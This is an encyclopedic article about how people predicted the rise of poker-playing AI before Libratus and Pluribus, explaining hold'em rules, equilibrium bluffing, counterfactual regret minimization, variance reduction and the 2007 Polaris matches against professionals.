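# Predictions about poker AI before Libratus and Pluribus

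## The game, its variants and how a match is measured

Computer poker is a branch of artificial intelligence research whose programs play poker against each other and against people. Poker drew researchers because players hide their cards and may bluff, whereas in chess and Go both sides see the whole board. For decades, people who knew the game or the research disagreed about how long professionals would stay ahead of the programs. Matches involving four programs later tested their predictions. Claudico, from Carnegie Mellon University, lost to a team of professionals in 2015. DeepStack, built by researchers in Alberta and Prague, beat professionals in late 2016, and Carnegie Mellon's Libratus beat four specialists in January 2017. Pluribus, built by researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Facebook, won at six-player tables in 2019. Judging the predictions requires some knowledge of the rules,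 a little game theory and a sense of how much luck affects a poker result.

### One hand of Texas hold'em

All four programs played Texas hold'em. In an example hand, two players, Ann and Ben, start with 20,000 chips each. Before the deal, both must put chips in the middle so that there is something to win. Ann, the dealer for this hand, puts in 50 (the small blind) and Ben puts in 100 (the big blind). Each then receives two private cards. Ann has the nine and eight of spades, and Ben has the ace of diamonds and the jack of clubs.

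Now the first of four betting rounds begins. A player facing a bet can fold, which gives up the hand and any chips already committed; call, which matches the bet; or raise. Ann raises to 300 and Ben calls, so the pot holds 600. The dealer turns up three shared cards, called the flop: the jack of spades, the six of spades and the two of hearts. Ben has a pair of jacks. Ann has nothing yet, but one more spade would give her a flush (five cards of one suit), which beats a pair. Ben checks (declines to bet), Ann bets 400, and Ben calls. The fourth shared card, the turn, is the king of diamonds. Ben checks again, Ann bets 1,000, and Ben calls. The fifth and last shared card, the river, is the three of clubs, so Ann misses her flush.

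If the betting stopped there, both players would show their cards and make the best five-card hand they could from their own two cards and the five shared ones. Ben has the better hand, so he would take the 3,400 chips in the pot. Instead he checks, and Ann bets another 3,400. Ben worries that Ann has a king or something better, so he folds, and Ann wins 1,700 of his chips.

Ann's last bet was a bluff. Ben must call 3,400 for a chance to win the 6,800 in the pot, so calling breaks even if Ann is bluffing one time in three. He should always fold if she bluffs less often than that, and always call if she bluffs more often. A sound strategy must therefore specify how often to bluff as well as when. Brown and Sandholm (2017) write in their paper on Libratus that, more generally, "the value of an action depends on the probability it is played."

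### Limit, no-limit and the number of situations

In no-limit hold'em, a player may bet any whole number of chips from a set minimum up to everything they have. In limit hold'em, the rules fix the size of each bet and cap the number of raises. Either version can be played heads-up, meaning between two players, or with more. Six-player no-limit is the most popular form, according to Brown and Sandholm (2019) in their paper on Pluribus. Researchers nevertheless spent most of their effort on heads-up play, partly because the result shows more clearly which player is better. With only two players, nobody can collude, and a mediocre player cannot look good by winning chips from a weak third player.

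The usual research format for heads-up no-limit has blinds of 50 and 100 and stacks of 20,000 chips, or 200 big blinds. Both stacks return to 20,000 after every hand so that each hand is an independent sample of the same game (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017, *DeepStack*).

*Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games* (Johanson, 2013) measures the size of these games in two ways. A game state is a complete history of the game, including every player's private cards. A decision point counts as one all the states that the player to move can't tell apart because they differ only in the opponent's private cards. Heads-up limit has 3.162 × 10^17 game states but 3.194 × 10^14 decision points. Some papers give a smaller figure of 1.38 × 10^13 decision points because they treat hands as the same when they differ only by swapping suits. Heads-up no-limit in the research format has about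 6.4 × 10^161 decision points. Johanson calculated that the standard solving algorithm would need 523 terabytes of memory for limit, which was at least conceivable. For no-limit it would need about 10^138 yottabytes, and a yottabyte is a trillion terabytes.

The figure of 10^161 was often cited to show how hard no-limit is, but it depends heavily on how finely bets are divided. In 2009 the Annual Computer Poker Competition, where research programs played each other, used blinds of $1 and $2 with $400 stacks, and by Johanson's count that game had about 1.4 × 10^48 decision points. The next year the competitors multiplied both blinds and stacks by fifty. Stacks were still 200 big blinds, but players could still bet any whole number of dollars, so the count rose by more than a hundred orders of magnitude. Hardly any of that increase matters strategically. Johanson himself doubted that a program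 gains much from distinguishing a $99 bet from a $101 bet when the stack is $20,000. Even the smaller version is far too large to solve outright, so no-limit was much harder than limit by either count.

### Why a player can be unbeatable without reading anyone

Poker is a hidden-information game, also called an imperfect-information game, because players cannot see everything relevant, such as their opponents' cards. Heads-up poker is also a two-player zero-sum game, since whatever one player wins, the other loses. Game theory gives a precise target for such games, the Nash equilibrium. This is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own.

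Rock-paper-scissors is the standard example. A win counts as +1, a loss as −1 and a tie as 0. If Ann picks each option at random a third of the time, Ben can expect to win, lose and tie equally often whatever he plays, so his average score is zero. The same holds for Ann if Ben plays that way, so when both do, neither can gain by changing alone. If Ann instead plays rock 40 percent of the time and paper and scissors 30 percent each, Ben can play paper every round, win 40 percent of the time, lose 30 percent, and average 0.1 per round.

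The seats in poker are unequal. Let *v* be what the dealer wins on average when both sides play an equilibrium. If Ann is the dealer and plays her equilibrium strategy, Ben cannot push her average below *v*. Any change of strategy that did so would increase his own winnings by the same amount, and by definition neither player can gain by departing from an equilibrium. In the other seat, the same reasoning guarantees her at least −*v*. When the players alternate seats, the two amounts cancel, and her long-run average cannot fall below zero whatever Ben does. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) puts *v* for heads-up limit between 8.77 and 8.97 big blinds per 100 hands, which is a large edge for the dealer and a good reason to alternate.

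An equilibrium strategy in a two-player game guarantees only that a player will not lose on average. In rock-paper-scissors, choosing each move one-third of the time only breaks even against someone who always throws rock, while a player who noticed the habit would win every round. In poker, the equilibrium player does better in practice because opponents make mistakes, and many of those mistakes lose chips even if nobody detects them. "If they make mistakes, then what do I care?" Michael Bowling of the University of Alberta told Communications of the ACM, speaking of the two-player game. Real programs only approximate an equilibrium. Researchers measure the remaining gap as exploitability, which is how much worse a strategy does on average than an exact equilibrium when each faces an opponent who knows it perfectly and plays the best reply. The guarantee does not hold with three or more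 players, which became a serious argument about six-player poker.

### Win rates, and the luck inside them

Professionals quote results in big blinds won per 100 hands. Researchers use thousandths of a big blind per hand, written mbb/game, where "game" means a single hand. Ten mbb/game equals 1 big blind per 100 hands. A player who folded every hand would lose 750 mbb/game, the average of a forfeited big blind (1,000) and a forfeited small blind (500). Moravčík and colleagues note that professionals regard 50 mbb/game as a sizable margin. Ann's bluff earned her 17 big blinds, as much as a player winning at that rate makes in 340 hands.

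In *AIVAT*, Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016) simulated a million hands of heads-up no-limit with stacks of 100 big blinds. They found a standard deviation, the typical distance of one hand's result from the average, of about 13 big blinds. In limit it is nearer 5. The standard error of a measured win rate is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of hands, and the true rate lies within about two standard errors of the measured one 95 percent of the time. With a standard deviation of 13 big blinds, 10,000 hands leave a margin of roughly 250 mbb/game either way. Shrinking the margin to 50 takes about 260,000 hands, which would take a professional playing several hundred hands a day against a program well over a year. The 200-blind stacks of the research format allow even larger swings.

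A human team can therefore be well ahead after two weeks of play without having proved much. The professionals finished the 2015 match $732,713 ahead of Claudico over 80,000 hands, and Spice and Watts (2015) called the result a statistical tie in Carnegie Mellon's announcement, *Pros Rake In More Chips Than Computer Program During Poker Contest*.

Duplicate dealing is one of the two main ways organisers reduce the effect of luck. Two humans play the program at separate tables with the same cards but with the sides reversed, so the hand one human holds at the first table is the program's hand at the second. A run of aces then helps both teams equally. The University of Alberta's *The First Man-Machine Poker Championship* reports a 2007 limit match between its program Polaris and two professionals. Over 3,990 duplicated hands, Phil Laak won $2,670 and Ali Eslami lost $2,275. Adding their scores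 to offset the luck of the deal puts the humans $395 ahead, and the university found no statistically significant difference between the teams. Some luck remains because the betting can differ between tables. Once one human folds where the other calls, a bluff that happens to run into a strong hand at one table has no counterpart at the other.

AIVAT, the "action-informed value assessment tool" of Burch and colleagues, goes further by correcting the score of each hand after it is played. It starts from any rough estimate of what a situation is worth. Suppose Ann is a program, and before the river her position is worth 200 chips on average over all the cards that could come. If a spade comes and raises its value to 1,500, AIVAT subtracts the 1,300 chips of luck from her result. It similarly corrects for the program's own random choices, such as whether to bluff, because their probabilities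 are known. It also averages over the other private cards the program might have held, because an opponent who could not see them would have acted the same way.

The corrections average zero however bad the estimate is, because each one compares an outcome with the mean of all the outcomes that could have occurred, using the same estimate for both. A poor estimate removes less luck but does not bias the result towards either side, and nobody can improve their AIVAT score by playing to suit the method. In the no-limit simulations, AIVAT cut the standard deviation by 68 percent. The number of hands needed is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, so a match would need about a tenth as many. The margins below are based on those simulated figures.

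| Hands of heads-up no-limit | 95% margin, counting chips | 95% margin, with AIVAT |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | ±460 mbb/game | ±145 mbb/game |
| 10,000 | ±250 mbb/game | ±80 mbb/game |
| 80,000 | ±90 mbb/game | ±28 mbb/game |
| 120,000 | ±73 mbb/game | ±23 mbb/game |

A better estimate of what situations are worth reduces the variance further. Moravčík and colleagues used DeepStack's own evaluations and cut the standard deviation by 85 percent, which let them draw conclusions from matches of only 3,000 hands. The method became standard enough that *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (2026) lists DeepStack, Pluribus and several editions of the Annual Computer Poker Competition as its landmark uses. The method requires knowing at least one player's full strategy, and in a match against people that player is the program. Brown and Sandholm could therefore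 measure how Pluribus did against the human professionals as a group in 2019, but not how each of them did.

### Forecasts, odds and memories

What people expected before these matches is harder to measure than who won them. The best evidence is a forecast recorded before the event, because its fixed wording shows exactly what the forecaster claimed and can be checked against the outcome. In 1997, Daphne Koller and Avi Pfeffer wrote that it was unlikely anyone would ever solve "huge games such as full-scale poker". Bowling and colleagues quote this forecast in the paper announcing that they had essentially solved heads-up limit. Koller and Pfeffer were writing about solving poker, which is much harder than beating professionals at it. Libratus won its match without coming close to a full solution of no-limit.

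Betting odds are also dated, and they have the advantage that people risked money on them. They can be converted into an implied probability, which is the chance of winning at which a bet breaks even. At 3 to 1 against, a bettor risks one unit to gain three and breaks even by winning one time in four, so the implied probability is 25 percent. Bookmakers shorten their odds to leave themselves a margin, which makes the implied probability of every outcome slightly too high. In a thin market, odds can reflect which side bettors liked more than what well-informed people believed. Odds also move during a match, so a quoted figure is only useful if the day it was offered is known.

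Recollections are interviews and articles in which players or researchers describe, after a match, what they or "everyone" had thought before it. They are weaker evidence because the speaker already knows the result, which tends to distort memory. Motives also distort it, since a winning team's achievement looks larger if the experts had all scoffed, and a beaten professional may prefer to remember having had doubts. Nobody can check such an account unless an earlier record survives, and people who say "most people thought" rarely say how many. Recollections often include reasons, which forecasts include only sometimes and odds never do, so they are more useful for learning why someone doubted the machines than how sure they were.

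## The view that hidden cards and bluffing would keep machines out

Before Libratus won, some people believed that machines might master chess and Go but that poker was "too human to be automated". Software Engineering Daily's *Poker Artificial Intelligence with Noam Brown* described the belief this way in May 2017, a few months after the match, without naming anyone who held it. Records from before the matches contain three more precise claims, any of which could be true without the others: that bluffing requires reading people, that hidden cards defeat the search methods used in chess, and that no-limit hold'em is too large to compute.

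### Who made the three claims

People contrasted chess with bluffing long before anyone wrote a serious poker program. The mathematician John von Neumann, who founded game theory, did so in a taxi during the Second World War, according to the science writer Jacob Bronowski, who was riding with him. In Bronowski's telling, von Neumann called chess "a well-defined form of computation", because every position has a right move even if nobody can work it out. Real life, he said, "consists of bluffing, of little tactics of deception" and of wondering what the other man thinks one means to do. The quotations come from Bronowski's 1973 television series and are presumably a recollection, not a transcript, according to Today in Science History's *Bluff Quotes*.

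Von Neumann meant that bluffing could be analyzed mathematically, though on their own the words sound like a claim that it lies beyond calculation. In the version that Bowling and colleagues quote, he went on to say that games of this kind were what his theory was about. He had published its central theorem in 1928, partly to find a mathematical reason for bluffing in poker.

Darse Billings made the fullest case for reading opponents. He started the University of Alberta's poker research in 1992 and played professionally from 1996 to 1999, according to his thesis, *Algorithms and Assessment in Computer Poker* (2006). *Poker as a Testbed for Machine Intelligence Research* (1998), by Billings, Papp and colleagues, listed what a world-class program would need. Game theory could supply a bluffing frequency, according to the paper, but to find profitable bluffs a player had to predict how likely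 the opponent was to call. Modelling the opponent had brought only limited success in other two-player games, but in poker it was "essential to success". A program also had to vary its own play, since people quickly exploit a predictable opponent, however strong it is otherwise. *The challenge of poker* (2002), by Billings, Davidson and colleagues, again called opponent modelling essential to high performance.

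*AI for Poker* (2006), a blog post, described bluffing as thinking about what the opponent will think the player thinks. Calling a bluff adds another layer, and fast tournament play adds one more, which brings people to about the limit of what they can follow. Taken at face value, this would mean that a program needs some theory of other minds before it can bluff well. The post itself suggested a more modest start, with a program that sorted opponents into types such as aggressive and passive.

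The objection about search is more technical. A chess program looks ahead through possible moves and replies, scores the positions it reaches, and works backwards to the move that does best against the best replies. The standard method, alpha-beta search, saves time by abandoning a line of play once it has proved worse than one already examined. IBM's Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second in its 1997 match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov. This kind of search relies on each position having a value of its own, so that someone who finds a half-finished game can look for the best move without knowing how the players got there.

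Billings explains that before the flop, a poker player with two private cards faces 1,225 possible opposing hands and has to act the same way against all of them, because the player cannot tell which one the opponent holds. A program therefore cannot find the best action against each hand separately and then combine the answers. It also cannot judge a bet from the position alone. When Ann bets on the river, the value of Ben's call depends on how often she would have bet with a worthless hand, and therefore on how she plays hands she does not hold. In *Science AMA Series*, a public question-and-answer session about Libratus, Sandholm and Brown (2017) gave the same reason why poker had needed completely different techniques from chess and Go.

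Luck alone did not keep programs from reaching the level of the best human players at backgammon, which uses dice. Scrabble players conceal their tiles, but Billings notes that this plays a minor part in strategy, and programs surpassed every human there too. In poker, by contrast, the bets reveal something about the hidden cards, or seem to. Billings and his colleagues were right that chess methods would not transfer, and the dates support them. Heads-up limit has fewer game states than checkers, yet Bowling and colleagues point out that a poker program first won a meaningful match against professionals 17 years after the checkers program Chinook first beat the world champion, Marion Tinsley, in a game. Libratus and DeepStack eventually searched during play, but only after their developers had found a way to do so that accounted for hidden cards.

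Daphne Koller and Avi Pfeffer thought the obstacle was poker's size rather than bluffing. In *Generating and Solving Imperfect Information Games* (1995), they observed that AI research had typically ignored games like poker, and presented Gala, a system for describing and solving them. In 1997 they wrote that nobody was likely ever to solve full-scale poker. Pena (1999), in *Koller and Pfeffer's work*, quotes this forecast and their reason for it. Gala could solve games with tens of thousands of nodes, where a node is one point in the tree of everything that can happen. That was enough for poker with a deck of three or eleven cards, but five-card draw with a full deck has more than 10^25 nodes. They wrote that the situation had become "quite similar to that of perfect-information games", with fairly efficient algorithms and enormous trees. Their algorithm already computed the right mixture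 of actions for small games, but they expected the number of situations to defeat it in large ones.

None of these researchers predicted that professionals would stay ahead, and they mostly hoped to overcome the obstacles they described. Billings and his colleagues quoted Koller and Pfeffer's sentence in 1998, and in the same paper said they meant to build a program of world-championship calibre. By 2006 Billings thought the best programs were "beginning to pose a serious threat", though none had yet surpassed all human players.

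### From limit to no-limit to full tables

Poker players narrowed their doubts about machines as programs improved. Card Player's 2019 article *Poker Bot 'Pluribus' Beats Top Humans In Six-Max No-Limit Hold'em* describes how this happened. When programs first threatened professionals, players took some solace in thinking that machines excelled only at limit and that the complexities of bet sizing kept no-limit safe. After Libratus won in 2017, they comforted themselves that machines could win only heads-up, until Pluribus won at six-player tables.

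Card Player's account is retrospective. It names nobody who took this comfort and quotes nothing written at the time, and its sequence makes a convenient introduction to an article about Pluribus. Some older records do fit the sequence. Alberta's program Polaris narrowly lost to professionals at limit in 2007 and narrowly won in 2008, years before any program beat professionals at no-limit. The last stage also appears in an article from the time. On 23 January 2017, when Libratus was almost $800,000 ahead and a little past the halfway point of its match, MIT Technology Review's *Why Poker Is a Big Deal for Artificial Intelligence* (2017) said humans would still deserve a seat at the card table if it won, because its techniques could not master multiplayer no-limit. This claim covered only one set of techniques, so it was narrower than the comfort Card Player describes.

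The fallback claims about no-limit and multiplayer poker each had some technical basis. Letting players choose their bet size greatly increases the number of possible situations, and with a third player, an equilibrium strategy is no longer guaranteed not to lose. But limit players bluff too, so if bluffing had required human insight, limit hold'em would have been as safe from machines as no-limit. Anyone who conceded limit but expected bet sizing to stop machines had already given up the claim about reading people.

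### How often to bluff, worked out for one bet

A small example shows why bluffing need not involve psychology. Ann and Ben are in the last betting round with 100 chips in the pot. Ann can check or bet 100. Half the time she holds an unbeatable hand and half the time a worthless one. Ben's hand beats only the worthless one. If Ann bets, he can call or fold.

Let *b* be the share of Ann's bets that are bluffs. When Ben calls a bluff he wins 200, the pot and Ann's bet. When he calls an unbeatable hand he loses 100. On average a call earns him

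200*b* − 100(1 − *b*) = 300*b* − 100,

which is zero when *b* is one-third, the same fraction as in the sample hand, where the bet was also the size of the pot.

Now let *c* be the share of Ann's bets that Ben calls. With a worthless hand, Ann earns nothing by checking. If she bluffs, she wins the 100 in the pot when Ben folds and loses 100 when he calls, so a bluff earns her

100(1 − *c*) − 100*c* = 100 − 200*c*.

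This is zero when *c* is one-half. Ann should bluff with every worthless hand if Ben calls less often than that, and never bluff if he calls more often.

When one in three of Ann's bets is a bluff and Ben calls half the time, neither can gain by changing strategy, so these strategies form a Nash equilibrium. Ann holds unbeatable and worthless hands equally often, so she bluffs at the right rate by betting all her unbeatable hands and half her worthless ones. With any other pair of frequencies, the players keep adjusting to each other. If Ann bluffs too much, Ben calls every bet, so Ann stops bluffing. Ben then folds to every bet, and Ann starts bluffing again.

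| What Ann does with worthless hands | Ben's best reply | Ann's average per hand |
|---|---|---|
| Never bluffs | Always fold | 50 |
| Bluffs with half of them | Calling and folding do equally well | 75 |
| Bluffs with all of them | Always call | 50 |

In equilibrium, Ann's bluffs earn nothing on average, but they force Ben to call half the time, so her unbeatable hands earn 150 instead of 100.

Researchers described bluffing this way while the Libratus match was still going on. Vincent Conitzer, who teaches game theory at Duke University, told MIT Technology Review that players who never bluff and players who always bluff are both bad, and that game theory provides the right way to randomise. A player has more freedom in a real hand than in the example. Billings notes that if a situation calls for bluffing 10 percent of the time, the player can choose when to do it as long as the overall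 balance is right.

The calculation doesn't use Ben's face, his temperament or his opinion of Ann. The layers of mutual guessing in *AI for Poker* stop mattering at these frequencies, because Ben gains nothing by reasoning one layer deeper. Even if he knows Ann's strategy exactly, he can't tell whether this particular bet is a bluff.

### How self-play produces a bluff

The one-bet game can be solved with a few lines of algebra. Solving real poker means finding such frequencies at trillions of decision points, and each frequency depends on the others. From 2007 the leading method for finding them was counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), in which a program repeatedly plays against itself and shifts towards the actions that would have done better in earlier play.

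Kuhn poker, which the mathematician Harold Kuhn described in 1950, is small enough to follow by hand. The deck has a jack, a queen and a king. Ann and Ben each put in one chip and receive one card. Ann can pass or bet one more chip. If she bets, Ben calls or folds. If she passes, Ben can pass or bet. If he also passes, the higher card wins. If he bets, Ann calls or folds. The winner gains two chips if a bet was called, and one otherwise. Each player has six decision points, two for each possible card.

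At every decision point, CFR keeps a running total of regret for each action. An action's regret is how much better it would have done than the mixture of actions the player actually used. All the totals start at zero, and a player with no positive totals chooses at random, so in the first iteration both players take each option half the time. Suppose Ann has the jack, the worst card, and has to decide whether to bet.

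If she bets, Ben calls half the time and she loses 2. He folds the other half of the time and she wins 1. Betting is worth ½(−2) + ½(1) = −0.5.

If she passes, Ben passes half the time and she loses 1. The other half of the time, he bets and she folds or calls at random, losing 1 or 2, for an average loss of 1.5. Her expected result from passing is ½(−1) + ½(−1.5) = −1.25.

Ann's even mixture of the two is worth −0.875. Betting would have done 0.375 better and passing 0.375 worse, so her totals become +0.375 for betting and −0.375 for passing. The "counterfactual" part of the full method multiplies each regret by the probability that the deal and the opponent's choices lead to this decision, leaving out the player's own choices. Here that probability is always one-third, the chance of receiving the jack, so it scales both totals equally and can be left out here.

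The next strategy comes from a rule called regret matching, under which the player chooses each action in proportion to its total and never chooses one with a negative total. Only betting has a positive total, so in the second iteration Ann bets every time she has the jack, which is a bluff because the jack is the worst possible card.

It has also produced far too much bluffing. Ben's totals also changed in the first iteration. Calling with a queen or king did better than folding, so in the second iteration he calls every bet Ann makes with the jack, and she loses 2 each time. If she had passed, Ben would have bet and she would have folded, losing only 1. Betting therefore adds nothing to its total and passing adds 1. The totals are now 0.375 for betting and −0.375 + 1 = 0.625 for passing, so in the third iteration Ann bluffs with the jack 37.5 percent of the time.

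The strategies keep swinging, but their average over all the iterations approaches an equilibrium. In the equilibrium of Kuhn poker, Ben always bets the king after Ann passes, and he bluffs with the jack one time in three. When Ann holds the queen, Ben is equally likely to hold the king or the jack, so one in four of his bets is a bluff. That is the correct proportion for a bet of 1 into a pot of 2, because Ann's call risks 1 to win 3. The method produces these bluffs from the rules and payoffs alone, without examples of human bluffing or a built-in concept of a bluff.

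CFR also made it practical to solve much larger games. The oldest method of solving games listed every complete plan a player could follow. Leduc hold'em, a toy game with six cards and only 288 decision points, has more than 10^86 such plans. In the 1990s, Koller and her colleagues avoided this listing by describing strategies more compactly, and in 2005 Andrew Gilpin and Tuomas Sandholm used their approach to solve a game with 3.94 million decision points. CFR stores only a few numbers for each action, so the memory it needs grows in proportion to the number of decision points. By 2012, researchers had applied it to games with 38 billion decision points.

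In January 2015 Bowling and colleagues announced that they had solved heads-up limit hold'em, which has 13.8 trillion decision points by the smaller count. They used a variant called CFR+, which immediately resets a negative total to zero so that an action that starts to look good returns to play sooner. In the Kuhn example, CFR+ would have started the second iteration with passing at 0 instead of −0.375, and Ann would have bluffed 27 percent of the time in the third. For limit hold'em, the team ran 1,579 iterations on 4,800 processor cores over 68.5 days.

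The resulting program, Cepheus, is exploitable for 0.986 mbb/game, just under the 1 mbb/game threshold the team had set for calling the game essentially solved. Below that threshold, someone who played the perfect counter-strategy at 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years would still have at least a one-in-twenty chance of finishing behind. As dealer, Cepheus almost never opens by merely calling, which most experts also advise against. However, it almost never makes the last permitted raise before the flop, even with a pair of aces, while some strong players make that raise with many hands.

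That settled the size objection for limit poker, 18 years after Koller and Pfeffer's forecast. The objection still applied to no-limit, where programs had to solve a much smaller version of the game and refine the resulting strategy during play.

### What reading opponents still adds

Equilibrium play wins less than it could against an opponent who makes mistakes. In the one-bet game, if Ben calls half the time, Ann averages 75 chips a hand whether she bluffs with all her worthless hands or none. If he noticed either habit and adjusted, he could hold her to 50. Billings used the same pair of opponents, one who bluffs far too often and one who seldom bluffs, to argue that a good player must adjust in opposite directions. Equilibrium strategies cannot do this. He described them as static, oblivious to the opponent and inclined to give the other side "far too much credit".

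Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, had raised a similar objection about checkers in 1960. In *Some moral and technical consequences of automation*, he argued that nobody could reason through every best reply to every best reply. He also saw no reason to think that doing so would be the best policy against an opponent who also had limits.

Adjusting is risky, however. Suppose Ben decides that Ann never bluffs and starts folding every time. If he is wrong, or if she notices and begins to bluff with everything, she collects 100 chips a hand instead of 75. He therefore risks losing 25 chips a hand for the chance to gain 25. By contrast, if Ann checks an unbeatable hand, she wins 100 chips when a bet would have earned 150 on average, and Ben benefits without having to notice anything.

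Bowling and colleagues measured the difference by testing older limit programs, whose strategies they could examine in full. They calculated how much each program would lose to a perfect counter-strategy, then recorded how much most of them lost to Cepheus over two million hands. Both losses are in mbb/game.

| Program | Loss to a perfect counter-strategy | Loss to Cepheus |
|---|---|---|
| Polaris 2007 | 276 | 26 |
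| Polaris 2008 | 235 | 22 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 441 | 19 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106 | 8 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 37 | 9 |

An opponent with perfect knowledge of Polaris 2008 would have won more than ten times as much from it as Cepheus did. That is an upper limit, because no real opponent has such knowledge and acquiring it is slow. The International Computer Games Association (ICGA) lists sparse information among poker's difficulties, because many hands end without anyone showing their cards. Billings reports that Bret Hoehn, a student at Alberta, studied opponent modelling in Kuhn poker and found serious limits on fast learning even in that game, which uses a three-card deck. Alberta's adaptive program Vexbot learned to beat every other known program by a large margin, but only "eventually", in Billings's word, and a human opponent can change style in the meantime.

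The Alberta group's own results soon weakened its claim that opponent modelling was essential. Poki, its opponent-modelling program and the subject of the 2002 paper, could beat the average player in a low-stakes casino game. A year later, Billings, Burch and colleagues computed approximate equilibrium strategies for heads-up limit. The resulting programs did not model their opponents, yet they defeated strong human players and could compete with world-class ones. The comparison is not quite fair, because Billings and his colleagues first made the claim about tables of eight to ten players, and an equilibrium strategy is guaranteed not to lose in the long run only in two-player games.

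Cepheus later faced a larger test against people, when anyone could play it on a website after January 2015. Visitors played more than 3.5 million hands over two years. To compare players of different strength, Bowling and colleagues took the 821 usernames with at least 500 hands. They ranked them on half of their hands and measured the results on the other half, so that luck in the ranking would not carry over into the measurement. Cepheus won 225 mbb/game from the bottom fifth and 87 from the top fifth, which is still a sizable margin by professional standards. The players were volunteers, and their skill can't be known from their usernames. But Cepheus beat them without adapting to any of them, because they made enough errors on their own.

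The Libratus match tested the claim about reading people, and its conditions favoured the humans. Sandholm and Brown said they had agreed with the professionals beforehand that Libratus would not use information from outside the game, including how long an opponent took to act. The professionals could use any timing tells from the program. Libratus kept no statistics on its opponents and never looked at their cards, even when a showdown revealed them.

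Sandholm and Brown doubted that reading tells would have helped Libratus much against players that good, who could take the same time over every decision or wear a bag over their heads. They thought it far more important to keep the program from giving off tells of its own, such as never bluffing. In their view, its advantage lay in calculation. A person can balance bluffs and strong hands across one or two bet sizes in a given spot, while Libratus could do so across ten. It also bet anything from a tenth of the pot to twenty times the pot, whereas humans mostly bet between half the pot and the full pot.

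Libratus only approximated an equilibrium, so the guarantee against losing did not strictly apply to it. The professionals lost even though they had 120,000 hands in which to find a flaw and timing to help them.

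## The view that machines would win within a few years

In July 2007, the day before the University of Alberta's program Polaris first played professionals, the Associated Press (2007) reported a general expectation that computers would overtake even the best poker players within a decade, without naming anyone who held it. After the match, Route Fifty (2007), a news site about government, attributed a similar ten-year forecast to computer scientists. The forecast was right for heads-up play, since Libratus won in January 2017, six months before the ten years were up. If it also covered full tables, it was about two years too optimistic.

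The case for an early win rested mostly on the trend in match results. Programs lost easily to a professional in 2005, but Polaris came close to winning in 2007 and won in 2008. These matches were all short, and Polaris played both of its matches at limit poker.

### Claims and forecasts before 2007

The poker writer Mike Caro believed his own program had caught up with professionals in the early 1980s. He began writing Orac (his surname spelled backwards) for a modified Apple II in 1981, starting with limit and moving on to heads-up no-limit. In *Decades later, poker history repeats itself*, Caro (2008) recalled that it "rolled over professional-level opponents" in private tests in 1983, but he gave no scores.

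Orac played in public at the 1984 World Series of Poker. Tom McEvoy, the reigning world champion, bet enough to put Orac all in with an ace and a nine, and Orac called with an ace and a queen. McEvoy had about one chance in four of winning the hand. A nine came on the flop and he won the match, as he confirmed in his own account. Doyle Brunson, who had won the championship twice, beat Orac on the first hand of their first match. Caro had expected Brunson to test the machine with a bluff, so he had programmed it to call an all-in bet on that hand with any pair or with ace-jack or better. In a second match, Orac held two-thirds of the chips when Brunson ran short of time and conceded.

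When newspapers reported in 2008 that a computer could finally compete with professionals, Caro responded, "Been there, done that." His evidence was far too weak to support that claim, because one or two all-in hands decided most of the matches he relied on.

A short match could mislead in the other direction too. In 2005 the professional Phil Laak beat both a University of Alberta program and the winner of a robot championship in Las Vegas. Harford (2006) wrote in *The poker machine* that nobody was surprised. The Alberta group objected that with so few hands and such fast-rising blinds, the result of his match with its program was "little more than a random coin-flip".

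Harford's May 2006 article also contains some of the clearest forecasts from before the Polaris matches. Darse Billings of the Alberta group believed that programs would "eventually play better than all human beings", but he set no date. He dismissed the dozens of bots then playing online as losing money to everyone else. Chris Ferguson, the 2000 world champion, who held a doctorate in computer science, agreed with the forecast. He thought programs would already have beaten people if researchers had spent a tenth as much on poker as on chess. Andy Bloch, a professional player trained at MIT, expected two-player hold'em to be solved soon. In Harford's account, he did not distinguish limit from no-limit. Limit was solved almost nine years later, and no-limit was still far from solved when Libratus won.

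Ferguson and Bloch were professional players, so opinion did not divide neatly between researchers and players. Howard Lederer, another leading professional, told Harford that "psychology trumps game theory" because so many opponents were weak. His argument did not rule out a program that could beat him while winning less than he did from weak players.

### Polaris against professionals

Polaris met Laak and Ali Eslami in Vancouver on 23 and 24 July 2007. They played four sessions of limit hold'em with duplicate cards, and each man was due to play 500 hands per session. Bets were $10 in the first two betting rounds and $20 in the last two. A difference of less than 25 small bets, or $250, counted as a draw. The organisers threw out a few hands because of technical faults and one misclick, which left 1,995 deals played at both tables, or 3,990 hands. The scores below come from the University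 of Alberta.

| Session | Eslami | Laak | Combined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +$395 | −$465 | −$70 | Draw |
| 2 | −$2,495 | +$1,570 | −$925 | Polaris wins |
| 3 | −$635 | +$1,455 | +$820 | Humans win |
| 4 | +$460 | +$110 | +$570 | Humans win |
| Total | −$2,275 | +$2,670 | +$395 | |

Polaris was a collection of programs with different styles. In the first and last sessions the team used "Mr. Pink", which Eslami said played close to a Nash equilibrium. "Agent Orange" played the second. According to Laak, its programmers had made it more aggressive by having it treat every pot as 7 percent larger than it was. For the third session the team used a "coach" program that monitored how three others were doing and moved them in and out of play, according to *In Poker Match Against a Machine, Humans Are Better Bluffers* (Markoff, 2007). Markoff thought the change had backfired, but about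 1,000 hands are too few to rule out bad luck.

The humans' $395 lead works out at 10 mbb/game. Without duplicate dealing, the margin of error on 3,990 hands of limit would be about ±160 mbb/game. Duplicate dealing narrows it, but not enough to make the lead significant, and the organisers thought Polaris might have made slightly better decisions overall. However, the rules decided the match by sessions won, and the humans had won more. *Humans Beat Poker Bot ... Barely* (Boyle, 2007) reported that the referee, computer scientist Michael Littman, declared them "clear winners".

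Laak rated the program more highly than its makers did. Halfway through the match, with the humans behind, he told Card Player's *Man Versus Machine* (2007), "I would bet on it against any human in the world". He thought the very best players would only tie with it. He also estimated that heads-up limit was about 10 percent solved and expected the researchers to finish solving it in the next few years. Jonathan Schaeffer, who had started Alberta's poker project, agreed that they would solve it but gave no date. After the match, Schaeffer told Boyle that Polaris was now competitive with professionals, though it would be "silly" to say it was in their league. Laak said heads-up limit was "so close to done it's not even funny". Boyle added that no-limit against several opponents was an entirely different problem.

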